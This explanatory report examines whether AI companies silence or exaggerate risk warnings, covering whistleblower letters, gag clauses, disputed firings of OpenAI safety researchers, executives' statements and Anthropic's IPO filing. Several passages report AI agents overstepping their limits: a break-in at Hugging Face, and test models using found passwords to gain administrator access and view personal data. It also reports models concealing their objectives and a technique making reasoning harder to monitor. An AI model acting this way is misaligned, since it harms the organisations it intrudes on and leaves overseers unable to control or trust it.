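The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" says, "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation." The signatures are consistent with that fear. Seven people gave their names, and six of them had already left OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

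The letter described dangers in general terms and revealed no specific incident, so readers had little to check. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* sympathised with people who warn of problems before they happen, but found that the safety argument had become "a bit tedious" after a year in which language models had been funnier than frightening. The signatories' confidentiality agreements probably covered the details that would have persuaded a sceptic, so the fourth request mattered most to them. That request is also the hardest for a company to grant, because some confidential information about risks would help an attacker.

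### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain barred staff for life from publicly criticising the company. The newspaper had examined one contract and interviewed two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Many staff had accepted the clause to be hired, whereas OpenAI employees had signed theirs when they left.

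The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been working on ways for AI to cut the electricity grid's energy use. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she came to see this work as "building the nice face of the devil" because the company said nothing about its cloud contract with Israel. She resigned in October over Google's military work, not out of fear of an AI catastrophe, as *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) makes clear. Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google and that she had decided to ignore the ban.

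Her resignation and another that month led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some cited George Orwell's *1984*. A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to people who have left. A spokesperson said that the ban in new contracts now ends when employment does. Existing contracts did not change, and Google has not disclosed how many people they bind.

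The executive's assurance makes a lawsuit less likely, but a later manager could reverse it. If Google never enforces the clause against former staff, it would lose little by deleting it from the old contracts too. New recruits are apparently still barred from criticising Google while they work there. Many employers expect the same loyalty, but few make products whose dangers only their staff can see.

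A clause can deter employees from speaking even if it is unenforceable. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an employee who told the Post that even if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". British law protects some disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says, but an engineer who is unsure whether a particular warning qualifies would have to pay a lawyer to find out, and could avoid that expense by staying silent. The clause didn't stop Liguori, but she was protesting about contracts that were already public knowledge. Someone who disclosed an unpublished test result would be taking a larger legal risk.

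### Who approves a company's research papers?

In August 2024, Kokotajlo also told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff still at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial, but it did not address his claim about the lobbyists.

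Two later departures fit his account. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing society for AGI, left in October 2024. Fortune reported that he said the company had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was turning into a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to Windows Central's summary of a Wired report. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo.

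The US State Department commissioned a firm called Gladstone AI to study the dangers of advanced AI. In its survey of the industry, the firm relays a broader concern that legal teams at large American technology companies were stopping researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in papers and other public statements. It also says that worries about public opinion and regulation shaped what the companies published about safety. Lawyers would have a motive, since a plaintiff could quote such statements in court. But Gladstone doesn't say who raised these concerns, how many people did or which companies they meant, so its survey adds little to the accounts of the people who gave their names.

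Those accounts also lack evidence that the NASA investigators had. The investigators could compare a scientist's draft with the release that headquarters issued, but nobody has offered such a pair from OpenAI. Companies also have good reasons to review papers, including trade secrets and security flaws, and a reviewer who removes a paragraph on catastrophic risk may honestly think it speculative. Some alarming work still gets published. Before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni started a position paper with authors from across the industry. It argued that researchers can still catch misbehaviour by reading a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem, but that this ability is fragile.

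### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team, for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). The main official complaint against Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers six months earlier. By his own account, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its weak security.

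In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders can't tell from the stated reason whether OpenAI was punishing a critic, because a company would give this kind of reason whether it was retaliating or the critic really had broken the rules.

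The same difficulty arises with Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whose dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety and had posted regularly about it in the preceding weeks, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, another AI company. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to look into the incident.

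A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Each also posted a short account online, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its policies for the investigation |
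| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what any of them did. In an internal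 memo that the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Some of this is undisputed. Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen. Korbak and Balesni accept that they communicated a lot with outsiders. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's three recommendations: give outside auditors a place inside the company, keep models' reasoning readable, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts.

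OpenAI says the rules were clear, while the letter says that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. The two sides also disagree about the company's motive. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and said the three had put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. Korbak says that METR was the only subject anyone mentioned to him and that he got nothing in writing, but OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it answered questions from Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI may have had other reasons that it never explained to him.

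Rumours spread about the firings. The three deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such techniques. They also say nobody asked them about a board-level memo that colleagues were discussing. METR declined to comment on the firings.

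Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether the firings were reprisals. The researchers have given the more detailed account, but it is one-sided, and OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying so little. The most helpful documents would be the written policy as it stood in August, the messages to METR, and records of what happened to other employees who had shared similar material or opened the wrong email. If OpenAI did not punish those employees, its explanation about sensitive information would look much weaker, but if it dismissed them too, the firings would look like ordinary enforcement of a strict rule.

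### How would anyone know if the firings frightened other staff?

The letter says that the firings and the company's handling of them have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because colleagues act on what they think happened. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If staff can't tell what led to the firings, the careful ones will avoid anything that might have. For example, an engineer might stop answering an evaluator's routine questions, even ones OpenAI would have been happy for them to answer.

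However, the three no longer work at OpenAI, and they have an interest in showing that their dismissal did wider damage. Better evidence would come from comparing what other employees did before and after 1 October. Researchers could count public posts about safety by OpenAI staff, papers written with outside organisations, and concerns raised internally. They would also need to look at other companies, because interest in safety rises and falls across the industry.

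Suppose OpenAI's safety staff published 60 posts about risk in September and 30 in November, while staff at a rival went from 60 to 50. If the general mood explains a fall of ten at both companies, about 20 of OpenAI's 30 missing posts need another explanation. Staff may have been afraid to post, or the three people who posted most may have left. If they did, the count should exclude them from both months. The comparison could also understate the effect of fear, since staff at the rival read the same news and may hope to work at OpenAI one day, so they may have held back too.

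An anonymous survey like the one Driscoll and colleagues gave to ecologists would measure the chilling effect at OpenAI more directly, especially if someone repeated it after each controversy. It should also include questions about pressure to exaggerate. Until someone collects such data, the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

### Reputation and the views of colleagues

Wang also complained that colleagues were hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us". In a small industry, such rumours can lose someone their job and also keep them from getting another. The safety executive accused of discrimination has a worse version of this problem, because employers who search for her name will find the accusation even if it was false. If it was true, readers may still wrongly suspect that OpenAI invented it.

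Colleagues can also change what a person believes without threatening them. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink at OpenAI, where the majority view and the staff's incentives shape what counts as reasonable. He thought it unsurprising that AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race to AGI. Employees influenced in this way may be sincere rather than afraid, but the public still gets a skewed sample of opinion.

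That sample became more skewed in 2024, when, by Kokotajlo's count, the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16. He described people "individually giving up" and said he couldn't speak for all their reasons. Goldman also notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered fears for humanity's survival overhyped. Many people inside AI companies agreed with them, so intimidation doesn't explain why those people didn't warn about that risk.

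### Employees who warned in public

Many employees have put their names to a public warning, which is evidence that fear is not as strong as the dismissed researchers suggest. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called for slower development of the most advanced AI. They included 394 people from OpenAI, according to the three researchers' letter. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier.

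This letter is the best evidence that AI workers can speak, but it applies to only one kind of speech. If a company were willing to fire four people over a letter, each of 394 signatories would run a risk of about 1%, while a lone critic would not have the protection of a group. The letter also asked for a slowdown across the industry, so signatories did not have to accuse their own employers. An employee could sign it comfortably and still be afraid to say that a particular model had failed a safety test. The number of signatures doesn't show why others didn't sign. Some may have been afraid, and others presumably thought a slowdown was a bad idea.

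A few people spoke publicly on their own while still employed. In February, the week the safety executive's dismissal became public, an OpenAI engineer wrote online, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The post alluded to widespread job losses and did not criticise OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had posted about safety for weeks before their dismissal. If the company told the truth about the firings, those posts are evidence that it tolerated such public comments.

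Most of the sharpest warnings of 2026 came from people who were leaving AI companies. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, had left Google DeepMind by July over a Pentagon deal that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. According to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he had urged stricter limits internally for months, and about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal.

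In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about AI systems going rogue. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, and that his resignation caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai also gave public warnings when they left Google DeepMind that month. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports that a former DeepMind employee said on 14 September that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out. Some executives of the leading companies joined the calls for a slowdown. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

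### Why do so many speak only when they leave?

The simplest explanation, which probably accounts for some of the pattern, is that people who resign no longer fear dismissal. Another is that an employee who thinks the company is dangerous may believe, as Turner apparently did for months, that arguing internally will achieve more than a newspaper interview. Journalists also pay more attention to a resignation than to an employee's repeated posts on the same subject, so the public may have missed earlier warnings.

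What the public hears also depends on who leaves and who stays. Imagine a company with 100 safety researchers, of whom 20 are badly alarmed. Half of the alarmed ones resign and say why, and everyone else stays and says nothing. The public hears ten warnings and no reassurance, so anyone relying on the leavers would overestimate the alarm inside the company, where four-fifths of the researchers were not badly alarmed. The resignations also reduce the alarmed share of the staff from 20% to 11%. The company's future statements will therefore sound calmer and understate what the original hundred believed, even if nobody there is afraid to speak.

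One way to tell fear from the other explanations is to look at what people said before they left. Someone who publicly praised the company's safety work until their last day, then called it reckless, probably held something back. Kokotajlo and Liguori were both uneasy for some time before the public heard from them. Kokotajlo had considered leaving before OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 and regretted staying until the following April. Liguori worked on the company's good causes while feeling, in her words, "so hypocritical".

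Besides the limits on publishing, Brundage gave a reason that has little to do with his employer's power over him. He said that warnings about the urgency of AI's dangers are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". People who suspect a sales pitch discount warnings from anyone who profits from AI, much as Morris's policymaker discounts an adviser who may be biased. An employee who gives up a salary to deliver the same warning is harder to suspect. So even if a company punished nobody for speaking out, a worried researcher who wanted the public to listen would have some reason to resign before doing so.

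## Does business pressure make AI companies play risk down or play it up?

Miles Brundage complained that people dismiss warnings from the AI industry as hype. Others suspect AI companies of hiding how dangerous their products are. Both suspicions are reasonable, because a company can lose money by admitting a danger and make money by advertising one.

### Reasons to play risk down

AI companies have a business reason to play risk down, because frightened people are less likely to buy their products. In a 2026 NBC News poll, 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that several chief executives privately feared a backlash strong enough to support a movement to ban AI. By October, lawmakers and White House officials saw outspoken AI leaders as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

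Investors can punish bad news, and AI developers depend on them. OpenAI, for example, lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Plaintiffs can also quote a developer's past warnings in court.

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, publicly asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said (Angelo, 2026). A week earlier a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the authorities found a manifesto warning that AI would exterminate humanity. Lehane criticised both people who promise a life of leisure and those he called "doomers", and said that extreme predictions had not come true. He wanted companies to explain why AI would be "really good" for people.

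Lehane was partly asking people to say less about a danger because talking about it might lead to violence. That is a more respectable motive than fear for sales, but it is as much a reason to tone down true warnings as false ones. An OpenAI researcher who read the interview could easily have concluded that a gloomy post would be unwelcome.

### Reasons to play it up

A company that says its product might end civilisation is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. If only a few careful companies can be trusted to build it, investors should fund those companies. A BBC headline in April 2026 expressed the suspicion that AI companies play up risk for commercial gain: "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them".

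Some warnings about AI also imply large sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. An employer who pays a junior analyst $60,000 a year might pay nearly that much for software that does the whole job, so an investor who believes the warning should also expect enormous revenue. The public, however, would be more likely to think about unemployment. This may explain why OpenAI, according to insiders who spoke to Wired, had grown wary of publishing research on job losses.

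The timing of some warnings looks convenient. In early June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced they had filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Within days both were also warning about AI systems that could design their own successors, and suggesting international schemes to slow development. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said this "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute called such statements a way to "manufacture public trust". Anthropic would pause only if no competitor took advantage, and few people expected that condition to be met soon, so the offer committed it to very little.

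Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, also accuses the AI industry of using talk of catastrophe to distract from present harms. He writes that even the nuclear industry never did this, because it always minimised the risk. He says that US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. However, a 2016 White House report did discuss superintelligent AI, though it concluded that it should have little effect on current policy.

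In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means rules shaped to serve the firms they govern. Rules can favor large firms simply by imposing costs that smaller firms struggle to bear. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The large company could therefore gain from the law even though it also had to obey it.

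### Capture and distraction predict different lobbying

Lobbying helps distinguish a company that wants to shut out rivals from one that only wants to distract politicians. The first should support strict laws, while the second should warn about the distant future and oppose any law that would take effect immediately.

In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies play up risk to capture regulators. OpenAI's opposition does fit well with the idea that companies play up extinction risk to distract from present harms, since its leaders had recently signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

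Anthropic is easier to suspect of regulatory capture because it has supported regulation more often. But the rules it backs mostly spare small companies. It endorsed California's later law, SB 53, which reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June mentions a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Few start-ups spend that much. The framework also says it may make sense to add a threshold based on a model's capabilities, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train. That could one day bring in smaller companies, so the charge of capture isn't absurd, but the rules Anthropic has asked for would mainly burden Anthropic and its largest competitors.

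Amodei rejected Sacks's accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks was not neutral either, as a technology investor working for an administration that wanted fewer rules. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called his claim "a convenient line" for people who want AI to advance faster. The US government has since sanctioned Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, so the company's reputation for caution has not been purely good for business.

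*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the one careful academic test of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It breaks the charge into steps, one of which is that such talk increases investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and alarmed people. They add that greater investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their argument also does not rule out that individual companies exploit fears they did not create.

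### Who warns, and what do they sell?

Defenders of the warnings often point out that most large technology companies play the risk down. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. At the end of 2024 nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Elon Musk was the only one of their leaders to have said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence.

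According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

This comparison refutes the idea that the whole industry is talking up extinction, but it is much weaker evidence against the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI use such warnings as marketing. Meta sells advertising and Amazon sells retail goods and computing, so neither needs the public to believe that AI is almost unimaginably powerful. The companies that warn most are the ones whose value depends on that belief, as we would expect if the warnings were marketing. We would also expect this if people who were already worried about AI had founded companies to build it more safely.

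The date of a warning is limited evidence of whether the speaker believes it. Musk was warning about AI before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. A person who gave a warning before he could profit from it probably believed it at the time, though he may have stopped believing it since.

### Sam Altman, 2015 to 2026

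Altman has spoken about AI risk for longer than OpenAI has existed, and his emphasis has changed several times.

| Date | What Altman said or did | His situation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Ten months before OpenAI's launch |
| June 2015 | Said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies first | Planning OpenAI |
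| January 2023 | Described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" | ChatGPT was two months old and Microsoft was about to invest billions |
| May 2023 | Asked senators for an agency to license powerful models, and signed the statement on extinction | Governments were drafting rules |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Shortly before his brief removal by the board |
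| September 2024 | Published "The Intelligence Age", an essay that names disruption to jobs as a downside and never mentions extinction | Raising money at a much higher valuation |
| May 2025 | Told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" | The new administration opposed such rules |
| June 2026 | Argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments | OpenAI had just filed for a listing |
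| September 2026 | Endorsed slower development | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer |

*OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (Business Today, 2026) reports the June post. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September.

The change between 2023 and 2025 looks like understatement under pressure. As OpenAI grew, it had more to lose from regulation and public fear, and its chief executive became more optimistic. The reversal on licensing is the most suspicious part, because the models had become much more capable in those two years. The case for checking them had hardly weakened, but the politics in Washington had turned against such checks.

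Sincere changes of mind could also explain much of this record. ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked, which may have reassured Altman, and the break-in of 2026 may have alarmed him again. Money doesn't explain every row, either. He warned of "lights out" while Microsoft was preparing to invest, so he evidently didn't think the warning would scare off investors. Altman had something to gain even in 2015, since by May he was already proposing a new AI laboratory to Musk, and alarm about Google's lead was part of the pitch. The February post is the least suspect. It is reasonable to think that Altman believed in the danger in 2015, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements what he believes now.

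### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Its "risk factors" fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

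The length of Anthropic's list of risks proves little, because much of it concerns ordinary matters such as computing contracts and the loss of key staff. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, published a list of its own that ran to 50,400 words.

Anthropic's SEC filing describes the risk of extinction more mildly than Amodei, its chief executive, has in public. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which says "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence doesn't name anyone who holds this concern or give a probability. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In September,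 one of Anthropic's researchers also put it above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company.

Something similar happened to the risk that AI will concentrate power. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei listed AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI to seize control. The passage on this risk that Nolan quotes from the filing says that AI could concentrate power and wealth "within and between countries", but does not blame any company.

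The filing is much franker about particular failures. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also tells investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", and that people have already got around its safeguards. These admissions suggest that the models are powerful, but a company that only wanted to look impressive would be unlikely to disclose that its safeguards fail.

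Liability probably explains both tendencies. Investors who sue over a misleading registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, so lawyers include every incident they can think of. But a figure such as a 20% chance of human extinction would be awkward to defend in court and easy for a later plaintiff to quote. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a news site, predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and liability, and they mostly did. In one typical passage, the filing says that a serious accident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new rules that "could adversely affect our business". Public fear of AI was also due to appear as a key risk factor, according to a CNBC report relayed by Gizmodo.

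The rules on publicity can also lead companies to say either less or more about risk. A company preparing to list must not promote its shares outside the official documents. Anthropic (2026) therefore announced its draft filing in June in a plain notice, which said that the number of shares and the price had not been set. A dramatic speech about the power of the next model could look like illegal promotion, so lawyers will want executives to say less. But if an executive has already warned the public about a danger, leaving it out of the filing would look like concealment, so the lawyers will want it included. Companies may generally go on releasing the kind of factual business information they released before, so a developer with a long record of warnings is safer repeating them than a rival would be if it suddenly started issuing them.

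OpenAI submitted its own S-1 confidentially in June, so the public could not compare its risk factors with Altman's essays. The company said the listing "may be a while" because it could probably carry out some of its plans more easily as a private company, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

### What the largest companies leave out

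The October 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues shows how unusual Anthropic is. They studied the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900, searching 539 documents for passages about AI. A language model sorted the passages into 24 kinds of risk, and human reviewers checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it said publicly that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

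Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts about which risks would do the most harm by 2030.

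| Risks the experts judged most severe | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging them |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| False information | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4% |
| Racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Concentration of power in those who control AI | 0% |

Across all 24 risks, a risk's severity was uncorrelated with how often companies acknowledged it. A company is more likely to mention a risk it could be sued over or fall victim to. Many of the companies that mention cyberattacks, for example, presumably fear being attacked themselves. No company acknowledged the risks of racing or concentrated power, although several in the sample are spending heavily to win the AI race. To acknowledge either risk, a company would have to describe its own strategy as dangerous.

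The general-purpose AI developers acknowledged the most risks, an average of 8.1 each, compared with 3.0 for companies that deploy AI. They may be more candid, or they may simply have more risks to disclose. A company's failure to mention a risk is weak evidence of distortion here, since a bank that thinks AI might destabilise society has no obvious reason to say so in an annual report. Commonwealth Bank of Australia helped pay for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the analysis.

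### A danger that an interested party did exaggerate

Tobacco and oil companies often understated risks, but the Cold War "missile gap" is a clear case of overstatement. American politicians and the US Air Force warned of the gap after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In August 1958 US intelligence officially estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence still believed the Soviets had about 120 missile launchers ready for use. That September, after satellites had photographed the likely sites, the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25, which was still above the real number of about four.

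The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, so the high figure suited it. But its officers were probably not lying. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and before the satellites, nobody could inspect most of the country. With so little evidence, people can sincerely believe the answer that benefits them.

Army and Navy intelligence thought the Soviets had only a few launchers. They were competing with the Air Force for the same budget, so the low figure suited them, but it was also right. Knowing what a speaker stands to gain therefore shows which way to expect an error, but not whether there is one. The same caution applies when Anthropic says that AI may escape human control and when a chip maker says that it won't. Photographs settled the argument about launchers in 1961. Tests can settle arguments about some abilities of today's models, but they can't be run on systems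 that don't exist yet.

### Which risks does each kind of firm have reason to shrink or enlarge?

Whether business pressure pushes a company to play risk down or play it up depends on the risk as well as the company. Warning about future AI in general makes the technology sound powerful without blaming anyone, while admitting that a current product is risky invites lawsuits and helps rivals. The pressures in the table are inferred from what each kind of company sells, and they don't show that any company has yielded to them.

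| Kind of company | Has reason to enlarge | Has reason to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that mainly sell AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | The power of future systems, the number of jobs AI could do, the danger of careless rivals | Faults in current products, harm to users, their own part in the race, their own growing power |
| Large technology companies with other businesses, such as Meta and Amazon | Attacks by outsiders, if they sell protection | Extinction and loss of control, addiction, concentration of power |
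| Makers of AI chips, such as Nvidia | The danger of falling behind another country | Anything that might justify limits on training or sales |
| Companies that use AI, such as banks and retailers | Faults they can blame on a supplier | Discrimination, errors and job cuts in their own operations |

Public opinion can reverse a company's incentive to play risk up or down. If voters become frightened enough to support a ban, even a developer that once profited from talk of superhuman machines has reason to calm them, as Lehane tried to do in April.

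Some companies, such as Google, also belong in two rows. Google sells advertising and owns Google DeepMind, whose leader signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2024, Google lobbied against California's safety bill. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in asking for strict limits on AI.

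## Have governments punished AI developers for what they say about risk?

A government can hurt an AI developer more than an angry customer can, because it can cancel contracts, ban products and scare off the company's other customers. When it acts against a developer that has warned about AI, it may be punishing the warning, pursuing a contract dispute, or trying to contain a model it thinks is dangerous. The US government pressured leading developers at least four times in 2026, but there is strong evidence in only the first case that it was punishing speech.

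### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputes.

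Anthropic's objections were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned officials that the company's own model, Claude, could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He discussed both dangers publicly in an essay in January 2026 and an interview in February.

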